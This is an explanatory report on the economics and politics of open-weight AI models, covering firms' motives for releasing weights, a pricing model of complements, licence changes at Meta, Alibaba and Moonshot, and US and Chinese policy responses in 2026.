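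Small models are still useful. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. For office work, Dhruv Amin of the app-building company Anything said that using the strongest models for everything was like "chartering a jet to cross the street" (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business software company DevRev, said open-weight models were almost as accurate on enterprise tasks. DevRev designed the test behind that claim, so it is weaker evidence than an outside comparison.

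### Tinker and SEA-LION

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, built a product on other companies' weights. The product, Tinker, is a fine-tuning service launched in October 2025. According to Hugging Face, all the models it offered were open-weight. Customers write the training procedure on an ordinary computer, and Tinker runs it in a data centre, so they don't have to manage the chips. The service uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added matrices and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Many customers can therefore share one copy of a large model while each trains a separate set of matrices, which they can then download.

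This gives customers more freedom than OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Using other companies' weights also let Thinking Machines start selling before it had released a large model of its own. By the end of July 2026, it had released one, Inkling, with 952 billion weights.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, uses government money to develop SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on SEA-LION, say it covers languages such as Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Filipino, which many global models handle poorly. These languages have much less training text than English, and too few paying customers to interest most large companies.

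AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. From 2024 it mostly trained existing open-weight models further on regional text, starting with Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma and later Alibaba's Qwen as well. Those companies had already paid to develop the models' general abilities, so the programme could spend its money on local languages. Lu and colleagues add that the government keeps full control of the adapted weights.

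AI Singapore still inherits some of the original developers' decisions, including their choice of tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. If they designed it mainly for English, it may split a Burmese sentence into several times as many tokens as the English equivalent, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. AI Singapore can replace the tokeniser, but the model then needs a lot of extra training to learn the new tokens. It can also switch to another base model, as it has done more than once, provided that some company keeps releasing good ones.

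## Why a company gives a model away

AI Singapore can keep switching base models only while companies keep releasing them. A large release may give competitors a model that cost more than $100 million in computing alone, so a company with shareholders needs a reason to do it. Companies state some of their motives, and outsiders infer others from how the companies earn money. Stated motives are more convincing when executives give them to investors, who can sue over misleading statements. Inferred motives are less certain, because a company can profit from a release without having planned to.

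### Making a complement cheap

Two goods are complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Language models run on computers, so cheaper models increase demand for computing.

Suppose every customer needs one unit of a model together with one unit of computing. The number of units they buy is 100 minus the sum of the two prices, and neither good costs anything to supply. One company is the only seller of the model, and another is the only seller of computing.

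If customers pay p for the model and q for computing, they buy 100 − p − q units, and the computing company earns q × (100 − p − q). It earns the most when q is half of 100 − p. Likewise, the model company earns the most when p is half of 100 − q. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. Customers then pay 66.7 per unit and buy 33.3 units, and each company earns about 1,111.

If the model is free, the computing company's best price is 50. It sells 50 units and earns 2,500, more than twice as much as before, while the customers' total price falls from 66.7 to 50. The computing company and its customers both gain because the two companies' combined price had been too high. Each company had set its own price without considering how much it reduced the other's sales.

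The computing company gains 1,389, so it could justify spending up to that amount to develop a free model itself. A company that sells only the model would lose its entire 1,111.

The gain vanishes if rivals can supply identical computing. Customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so the sellers undercut one another until the price reaches their cost, which is zero here, and the free model earns them nothing. Real competition is often milder, because data centres take years to build. If each company instead decides how much computing to offer, and the price settles where customers buy all of it, the gain shrinks more gradually:

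| Sellers of computing | Each earns if one company sells the model | Each earns if the model is free | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111 | 2,500 | 1,389 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,111 | 711 |
| 3 | 204 | 625 | 421 |
| 10 | 23 | 83 | 60 |

If a model costs 600 to develop, a company with one rival would still give it away, but a company with two rivals would not. The rivals get the same gain without paying for the model. A free release therefore makes the most sense for a company whose complement is hard to copy, or whose licence stops rivals from profiting too.

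### Meta's advertising business and its dependence on Apple

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so a free release would not undercut its revenue. Advertising brought in $38.7 billion of Meta's $40.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2023 (*Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call*, 2024). Meta's complement is the audience of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which no rival can reproduce by downloading Llama. Zuckerberg told investors on the same call that Meta releases general infrastructure but keeps its products proprietary, and that other open models would be available anyway.

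In the letter, Zuckerberg also complained about Apple's fees, its rules and the features it had blocked. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, which Meta estimated would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. If one company came to control the best AI models, Meta could find itself in the same position. A free model that many companies use and improve helps protect Meta against that, and the size of the estimated loss makes this stated motive easy to believe.

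Meta also hoped that outsiders would make its models cheaper to run. On a July 2023 earnings call, Meta (2023) pointed to improvements that developers had already made to the first LLaMA, including quantisation. The company expected to spend $27–30 billion that year on servers, data centres and other capital goods. Saving 1% of that would save $270–300 million, more than the estimated $170 million in computing for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But only part of the budget was for language models, and Meta has not published how much it saved.

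Llama brought in some money directly. Zuckerberg told investors on the July 2023 call that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would resell Llama through their clouds, and that Meta should get part of the revenue. The licence had special terms for the largest companies for this reason. He did not expect much money soon, and Susan Li, the finance chief, said Llama would not become a separate line of revenue.

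In March 2025, a newly unredacted filing in Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright lawsuit over Llama's training data, described revenue-sharing agreements between Meta and companies that host Llama. The filing did not identify which hosts paid, according to the Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. Zuckerberg had announced the plan to investors 20 months earlier, although the headline of Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta Profits From Llama AI Models Despite Denials* suggests that Meta had concealed it. The payments were probably small compared with Meta's advertising revenue.

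Zuckerberg's argument about revenue has since weakened. Meta now offers its own API and a coding product, Muse Code, so a free model could take customers from it. That gives Meta a commercial reason to include the revenue limit in the Muse licence and to keep some models closed. Its stated reason for caution was safety. Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). When Meta returned to large open-weight models in October 2026, the reasons it gave were giving everyone access to the best models and helping safety research. Neither the safety concern nor these later reasons explain why Meta charges larger companies.

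### Alibaba, Nvidia and Google

Alibaba sells cloud computing and gives away many of its Qwen models. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Cloud profits double, ten billion for Qwen"), gives the company's results for the quarter that ended in September 2026:

| Part of Alibaba | Revenue | Growth in a year | Adjusted profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud and computing | 61.0 billion yuan | 53% | 8.8 billion yuan profit |
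| AI laboratory and applications | 4.4 billion yuan | 51% | 10.5 billion yuan loss |

These results fit the idea of losing money on models to sell computing, although the cloud's profit did not quite cover the laboratory's loss. AI products accounted for 49% of the cloud business's recurring revenue from outside customers, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026) ("Alibaba earnings call"). But customers can run Qwen on any cloud, and Alibaba also rents computing to other AI laboratories, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that revenue Qwen's free weights brought in. Alibaba attributed the laboratory's growing loss to spending on AI capabilities and on running its Qwen app, which are costs it would have had even if it had released no weights.

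Alibaba can limit what rival clouds gain from Qwen in two ways. It kept its largest models of 2025, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed and sold access to them through its own cloud. It is also developing its own chips, which it uses to run models for cloud customers and, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), to train its next Qwen model. If these chips make Qwen cheaper to run on Alibaba's cloud than elsewhere, Alibaba can keep more of the computing business that a free model creates.

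Nvidia comes closer to being the only seller of its complement. Its gross margin was about 75% in the financial year that ended in January 2025, a level few companies with close competitors reach. Almost any popular model increases demand for Nvidia's chips, including models that other companies paid to develop.

Nvidia still has a reason to develop its own Nemotron models. Google and Amazon design AI chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, and a good free model helps everyone else build products without using Google's or Amazon's services. Nvidia can also design its models to suit its hardware. It announced that the larger Nemotron 3 models would be trained in a 4-bit number format that its Blackwell chips handle directly. People can run Nemotron on other companies' chips, but Nvidia's customers benefit from that work first.

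Google sells both models and cloud computing. In February 2024 it released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, while keeping its much stronger Gemini models closed. At launch it offered new cloud customers $300 in credit, which suggests it hoped the free models would bring in cloud business.

In the numerical example, a company that owned both the model and the computing would earn 2,500 by charging 50 for the pair, however it split the price. Google owns both, so it has no general reason to give models away. It has a reason only where other companies' free models have already made it hard to charge. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had done this for small models by 2024, while Gemini faced less competition from free models.

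### Catching up with a leader

A company with a weaker model gives up less revenue by releasing it for free, because few customers would have paid much for it. A free release can also take business from the leader and attract outside developers who help the company catch up.

A Google engineer made this case in a memo titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. In the weeks after LLaMA leaked, hobbyists had run it on phones and laptops and used LoRA to fine-tune it for around $100. The engineer concluded that Meta had gained most, because people were improving a model built on its design and Meta could use their work in its products. He wanted Google to lead the open community, as it had with Android and Chrome.

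The memo was one engineer's opinion, and Google followed it only in part, releasing Gemma nine months later but keeping Gemini closed. He was right that outsiders would quickly make small models cheap and useful. He also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Free models have usually been some months behind the strongest closed models, so they have not been much of a threat to them.

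None of the best-known open-weight models since Llama 2 was the strongest available when it came out. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) cites a study by Habibi which found that the incentive to release a model may decline as its quality approaches the frontier. That would explain why OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed. It also suggests that a company might stop releasing its models openly once it catches up.

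OpenAI had fallen behind in open models by the time it released gpt-oss in August 2025, though it was not trying to catch up in overall quality. That January, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI said gpt-oss would widen access to AI and give people an alternative built in the United States.

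OpenAI also gave up little with this release. The larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid models, but OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later. In its gpt-oss announcement, OpenAI recommended the paid API to developers who wanted to process images or use built-in tools. OpenAI could therefore keep its most valuable products closed and still offer something to developers who were turning to Chinese models. This motive is an inference, but the timing supports it.

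### Setting a standard

A company can also release technology in the hope that others will build compatible products around it. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two free software libraries for building and training neural networks, are good examples because they have a longer history than open-weight models. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch in early 2017.

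Google's TensorFlow had a head start of more than a year over PyTorch but lost it. TensorFlow originally required programmers to describe an entire calculation before running any of it, whereas PyTorch ran each line immediately, which made mistakes easier to find. By 2019 PyTorch had overtaken TensorFlow at the main research conferences, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard in January 2020. Many of Google's own researchers later moved to JAX, another Google library.

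Meta has never charged for PyTorch, and competitors use it to train rival models. Meta benefits indirectly because chipmakers adapt their products to PyTorch at their own expense, new employees often know it already, and the company can run much of the code that researchers publish without rewriting it. Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for releasing Llama, telling investors in February 2024 that a standard makes it easier for Meta to bring outside innovations into its products. Meta transferred PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD on its board, evidently because it valued wide adoption more than sole control.

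A model is harder to turn into a lasting standard than a software library. Moving a large program from PyTorch to another library means rewriting much of it, but a developer can often replace Llama with Qwen by changing a few lines, then repeating the tests and any fine-tuning. AI Singapore, for example, has moved from Llama to Gemma and Qwen. Llama inspired useful tools such as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. But llama.cpp now also runs Qwen and many other models, so Meta's competitors benefit too.

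### Recruiting

Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that many of the best people want to work at companies that build the tools everyone uses. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar argument in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌 (Waves), saying that a company loses little by publishing and gains respect, which helps it attract talented people. In his view, a lead based on secrecy would not last, and DeepSeek's real advantage was its team.

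Openness did not stop researchers from leaving Google or Meta. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, left Meta and co-founded Mistral AI in 2023. When Meta rebuilt its AI laboratory in 2025, it reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. Openness may have helped Meta recruit less famous candidates, but it evidently did not attract everyone the company wanted.

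### Winning trust: DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot have no large cloud, chip or advertising business, so a free model does not help them the way it helps Alibaba or Nvidia. But it does earn them the trust of customers who would hesitate to use a Chinese API. A German manufacturer, for instance, may not want to send its designs to a server in China, or may worry that a government will cut off the service. It can avoid both problems by downloading the weights.

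A release also protects customers from depending on a single supplier, because it cannot be undone. Chip buyers once solved a similar problem by insisting on a second supplier. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its personal computer in the early 1980s, Intel licensed the design to AMD so that IBM would have a second source. Intel gave up some sales but won a customer that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

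A free model can be good advertising too. A week after DeepSeek released R1, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Some of the app's users might later pay, and a business that tests the free weights may decide that the developer's API is easier than running its own server.

DeepSeek can make money from an API even though anyone may host its models. In March 2025 it reported that charging R1's list prices for all use of its service on one day would have brought in $562,027, while renting the chips would have cost $87,072. Actual revenue was much lower, because DeepSeek charged less for V3, offered discounts at night and let people use its app for free. The figures also leave out research and training, but they suggest that a developer that knows its own model well can run it cheaply enough to compete with other hosts.

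Moonshot protects its API business more directly. Its 11-day head start with Kimi K3 and its licence terms for larger hosts limit competition in hosting, the complement Moonshot sells.

The two companies' owners may also have reasons to be patient. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang co-founded, and the fund paid for its early research. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million. If Moonshot's models increase demand for cloud computing, Alibaba may benefit as both a shareholder and a cloud provider, though neither Alibaba nor Moonshot has given this as a reason for releasing the models.

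### The long-term return on openness

Jamison and Yu used data from Hugging Face and the models' documentation to estimate how developers choose a model and how its owner decides how much to release. By their estimate, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that owners expect a later return, because outside developers adapt the model, the owner learns from their work, and the next version attracts more users.

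Zuckerberg's statements to investors fit this account, but the estimate is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Jamison and Yu assume that owners choose the most profitable level of openness, and they attribute whatever short-term benefits cannot explain to long-term value. If a company released a model to annoy a competitor, or misjudged the benefits, their method would count the effect of that motive or mistake as an expected future return.

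### Xu and colleagues' model of openness

A company that publishes a good model also helps its next competitor. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off. The results described here come from the latest version, from November 2026, which is more cautious than the first about the harm that openness rules can do.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, an established developer, the incumbent, sells access to its AI model. It chooses a high or low fee and how open to make the weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. A second company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for an application, and usage increases with the work the deployer puts into the application. In the second period, a new developer, the entrant, offers another AI model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

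Openness earns the incumbent money by making its model cheaper to adapt. Adapting the model costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η), where Q is the deployer's effort, c is a constant and η is the level of openness, so raising openness from 0 to 1 halves the cost of a given effort. The deployer then puts in more effort, which increases use of the model and the fees the incumbent collects.

The drawback comes in the second period, when the deployer can reuse what the incumbent published to adapt the entrant's model. The deployer's experience works in the incumbent's favour, because it makes the familiar model cheaper to adapt again. The strength of this effect is k, and the deployer stays if k times its first-period effort is at least as large as the incumbent's first-period openness. Depending on k, the incumbent chooses one of three strategies:

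- **Harvest:** When experience matters little, it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** When experience matters somewhat more, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays.
- **Dominate:** When experience matters a great deal, it charges the low fee to encourage use. The deployer gains so much experience that the incumbent can afford to be fairly open without losing it.

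With one of the paper's sets of illustrative values, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can reach 1.5. The formulas then give the results below. Welfare is the sum of the three companies' profits and the users' benefit:

| k | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Welfare | Welfare if the law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154 | 154 |
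| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 56 | 154 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

A legal requirement helps most when the incumbent would otherwise defend its position, because it gives the deployer tools that the incumbent was withholding. It backfires in the last row, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Under full openness the incumbent will lose the deployer anyway, so it has no reason to keep its fee low and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and its second-period effort rises from 13.6 to 14.1, too little to offset the loss.

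The first version of the paper attributed the trap to forcing full openness on a dominant incumbent. The latest version shows that a rule requiring full openness can also help, as it does at k = 0.25. With these values, the rule does harm only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the analysis covers. Nobody has measured k for a real company, so this narrow range does not show that the trap would be rare. The trap can disappear if some of the deployer's experience is also useful with the entrant's model.

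The trap also requires an incumbent that can raise its fee after fully opening its model. Xu and colleagues have in mind a company like Alibaba, which releases Qwen models and also sells access to them. But if the weights have a permissive licence, other hosts can offer the same model for less, and a fee five times as high would drive customers to those hosts. Moonshot's licence gives it more control over the larger hosts, so it could more easily raise its price. A law that required companies to publish their weights but let them restrict hosting would therefore be more likely to backfire than one that also required a permissive licence.

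## When access is restricted, withdrawn or banned

No law requires a company to publish its models' weights, so it can release one model openly and keep the next one closed. Meta did this in April 2026, and Alibaba has changed its policy several times. A government can also cut off access, either by forbidding its own companies to use a foreign model or by stopping its developers from releasing one abroad.

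### What a downloaded copy guarantees

If a firm downloads a model and builds a product on it, the model's owner cannot switch off that copy, and the firm's legal right to use it is nearly as secure. The MIT licence has no clause that lets the owner withdraw permission. Meta can end a Llama licence only if the user breaks its terms or sues Meta over intellectual property.

A firm that uses an openly released model has no right to a better version, to corrections, or to the same terms for later releases. If it uses the model through a host, it may not have its own copy, and the host can drop an old model that few customers want. Such a firm would be wise to download the files while they are still online.

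| What happens | The copy a firm already has | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| The owner stops releasing weights | Keeps running under its licence | Available only from the owner, if at all |
| The owner tightens its licence | Keeps the old terms | Come with the new terms |
| The firm's government bans the model | Still works, but using it breaks the law | Probably fall under the same ban |
| The developer's government restricts exports | Keeps running | May never leave the developer's country |

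### Meta's retreat and return

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout with 109 billion weights and Maverick with 400 billion. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released its weights. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withheld the licence from companies based in the European Union, so a German company could build a product on Llama 3.1 but had no right to move it to Llama 4.

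That July, Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and, according to RedMonk, said at the time that the model was unsuitable for open release. By August Meta had changed its position, releasing the small Muse Glimmer and promising the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark.

Meta released those weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier, it had announced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports. Lambert ranks the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but puts Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both released that summer. Muse Spark Open was a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3. Meta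 gave away its best model in 2024, but it now gives away an older one and keeps the best closed, much as Google does with Gemma and Gemini.

### What happened to Llama's users

For about 16 months after releasing Llama 4, Meta offered Llama users no successor to download. Their copies still worked, but Llama 4's training data ended in August 2024, so its knowledge was two years out of date when Muse Glimmer came out. Connecting the model to a database could supply newer facts but would not improve its reasoning or programming, and competitors' models had advanced a great deal in both.

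Many Llama users seem to have moved to other models. Dunivin found that, among scientific papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, more than twice as many used Qwen as Llama. Meta's retreat may not be the main cause, because Llama had already fallen behind its competitors and Qwen offered good models in many sizes.

Users who returned to Meta's open models in 2026 found new licence terms. A company with 50 million users and $30 million in monthly revenue could use Llama 3.1 without asking Meta, but by Lambert's account it needs a separate licence for Muse Spark Open. A small firm that wants a model for a single graphics card can use Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has fewer conditions than any Llama licence.

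### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba has released hundreds of Qwen models but has usually kept the strongest ones closed:

| Model | Launch | Can anyone download the full model? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | No |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | First half of 2026 | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Summer 2026 | Yes, but some large businesses need a separate licence |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | No |

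Alibaba launched three closed models within three days, including Qwen3.6-Plus, according to the newsletter AI Central. Alibaba said it would keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes". In *Open weights are quietly closing up* (June 2026), the software developer Martin Alderson cited Meta and Alibaba as evidence that people could no longer count on good open-weight models.

Within months both companies had released large models again. Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's Max models with public weights, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. A version with 27 billion weights has a permissive licence, while the full model, with 2.4 trillion, has a custom one, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The custom licence requires companies that sell access to models or offer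 AI work assistants to have a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $50 million over any 12 months.

Alibaba then released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. People who built on that model can upgrade to Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's own services.

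Size may explain much of this pattern. A compressed model with 27 billion weights can run on a laptop, but few customers can run one with 2.4 trillion themselves. Publishing the larger model therefore mostly helps rival cloud providers, unless the licence makes them pay.

### Why Moonshot wants a share of hosts' revenue

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Open releases made Moonshot well known, but other companies could host Kimi K2 and keep all the income. Moonshot had too few chips to serve those customers itself, and after K3's launch it had to stop accepting new subscribers temporarily. It needed other hosts to meet demand, and K3's licence let it ask the larger ones for money.

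By August, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on the split, access to data, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Auditing matters because Moonshot's payment would depend on a count that only the host can see. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies, and Alibaba was seeking them for its own new open model.

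A licence that requires hosts to share revenue can make an open-weight model more expensive to use. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host that pays Moonshot 30% keeps $10.50 of each $15, so it has less room to cut its price. The licence may not explain the matching prices, since hosts also have little reason to discount a new model in high demand.

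### Can a release on this scale pay for itself?

Suppose a model like K3 costs $300 million to develop, including failed experiments and salaries. If Moonshot gets 30% of hosts' revenue, hosts must sell $1 billion of access to cover that cost. K3 was Moonshot's newest model for 99 days, from 16 July to 23 October. Hosts would have had to sell about $10 million of access a day to cover the cost in that time. Moonshot's own annual recurring revenue in May was a little over $200 million, or about $0.55 million a day, according to figures Fortune (2026) attributes to the company's financial adviser.

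This is a demanding test, because Moonshot keeps all the revenue from its own API, customers can still use K3 after its successor appears, and some of the research behind K3 probably also went into K3.1 Pro. But prices also fall quickly. K3.1 Pro costs a third less per token than K3 did at launch. Payments from hosts could plausibly cover part of the cost of a leading model, but so far Moonshot has relied heavily on investors, who put in $2 billion in May and valued the company at more than $20 billion.

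RedMonk concludes that open weights are "a tactic, not a business model", and adds that China's government helps to pay for them, partly through a national AI fund of about $8 billion. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) is more hopeful, citing Linux and Android, two free operating systems that support very profitable businesses. These are imperfect precedents for Moonshot. Many companies share the work of developing Linux, and Google pays for Android with money it earns from the phones' users. Moonshot has to pay for each new model itself and has no comparable business.

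A company with another source of revenue can afford to release a model that earns nothing directly. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models in December 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon released Ergo. Amazon can recover some of the cost by renting out computers to run it.

### The American accusations against Chinese developers

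Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models, as Meta did when it made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. The owners of closed models usually forbid customers to use the outputs to train a competing model. A competitor that breaks this rule can learn a good deal from an expensive model while paying only for API access.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In June a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing.

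In July, Kimi K3 renewed the debate over restricting Chinese models. On the 20th, Axios reported that officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, which together would stop short of an outright ban. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction and blacklist companies that secretly distilled American models. On the 22nd, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

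Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited its own changes to the architecture. Kratsios cited government information but did not publish it, and RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated. Anthropic reported in October that it had found industrial-scale distillation attempts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and restricted access to its models' reasoning. This evidence makes it more likely that competitors were copying Claude's outputs, but it doesn't establish how much K3 gained from them. A model can benefit from distillation and also have a better architecture.

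### The industry letter and its signatories

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter signed by a wide range of technology companies. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and by the end of the week the letter had 235 signatories. In the letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They acknowledged that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need capable models too and that closed models can also fail or be broken into.

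The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial rules, so that distillation in general stays legal. It does not mention China. This wording let companies oppose a ban without defending Moonshot.

Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips that run open-weight models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out such chips, and a month later all three were in talks to host K3. Smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI depend on open-weight models for much of their business. DoorDash, the delivery company, was sending some of its internal work to Kimi. SpaceX also signed, and was later among the companies with the most to lose, as the owner of Anysphere, whose coding model Composer 2 is based on Kimi.

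Anthropic did not sign. It sells only closed models and was the alleged victim of the copying, so it had a commercial reason to stay out, although it says its main concern is that dangerous models could circulate without safeguards. OpenAI signed, even though it also earns most of its money from closed models. The signatories' interests explain why so many competing companies agreed within a week, but don't make their arguments wrong.

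### What the United States did

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a plan for testing powerful models before release, which left out American open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the plan covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models might come under review later if they made a breakthrough. The US government did not ban Chinese models, and the plan did not stop American companies from using Kimi or Qwen.

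By 20 November, officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They were discussing a milder step, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, said it used few Chinese models and ran them only through American providers, which kept its data separate. Two House committee chairmen had also begun investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. A disclosure rule would leave the models legal but might make companies with government customers reluctant to use them.

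Congress was considering firmer limits on the government's own use. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software that relies on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation.

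The defence bill could affect many American products developed with Chinese models. A contractor that fine-tuned Qwen would be unable to sell the resulting model to the Pentagon, even if it never sent data to China. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, is a harder case. Fortune reports that the company used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's early training data, and officials would have to decide whether that makes Inkling "substantially derived" from a Chinese model.

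A wider ban would be easier to apply to K3 than to earlier Kimi models because Moonshot's licence for K3 involves contracts to share revenue. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit a free download, since the law may treat it as an exempt transfer of information. A contract to share revenue, however, is plainly a business transaction. The government could block such contracts by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list, and the large American clouds would then have to stop selling K3.

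Brookings argues against any ban by comparing it with America's high tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices for American buyers while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison fits companies that sell products openly, since they would have to obey a ban, but it fits individuals less well. Customs officers can stop a car at a port, but it is hard to stop people from sharing a file that thousands already have.

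### China's draft export controls

China could also restrict the supply of its models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

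The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The exemption covers K3 but would not obviously protect an unreleased model. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might still need government permission to publish a restricted model's weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

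The proposal did not end large Chinese releases. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared. But if the final rules are strict, a European or American company that builds on Kimi could lose access to the next version without any decision by Moonshot or the company's own government.

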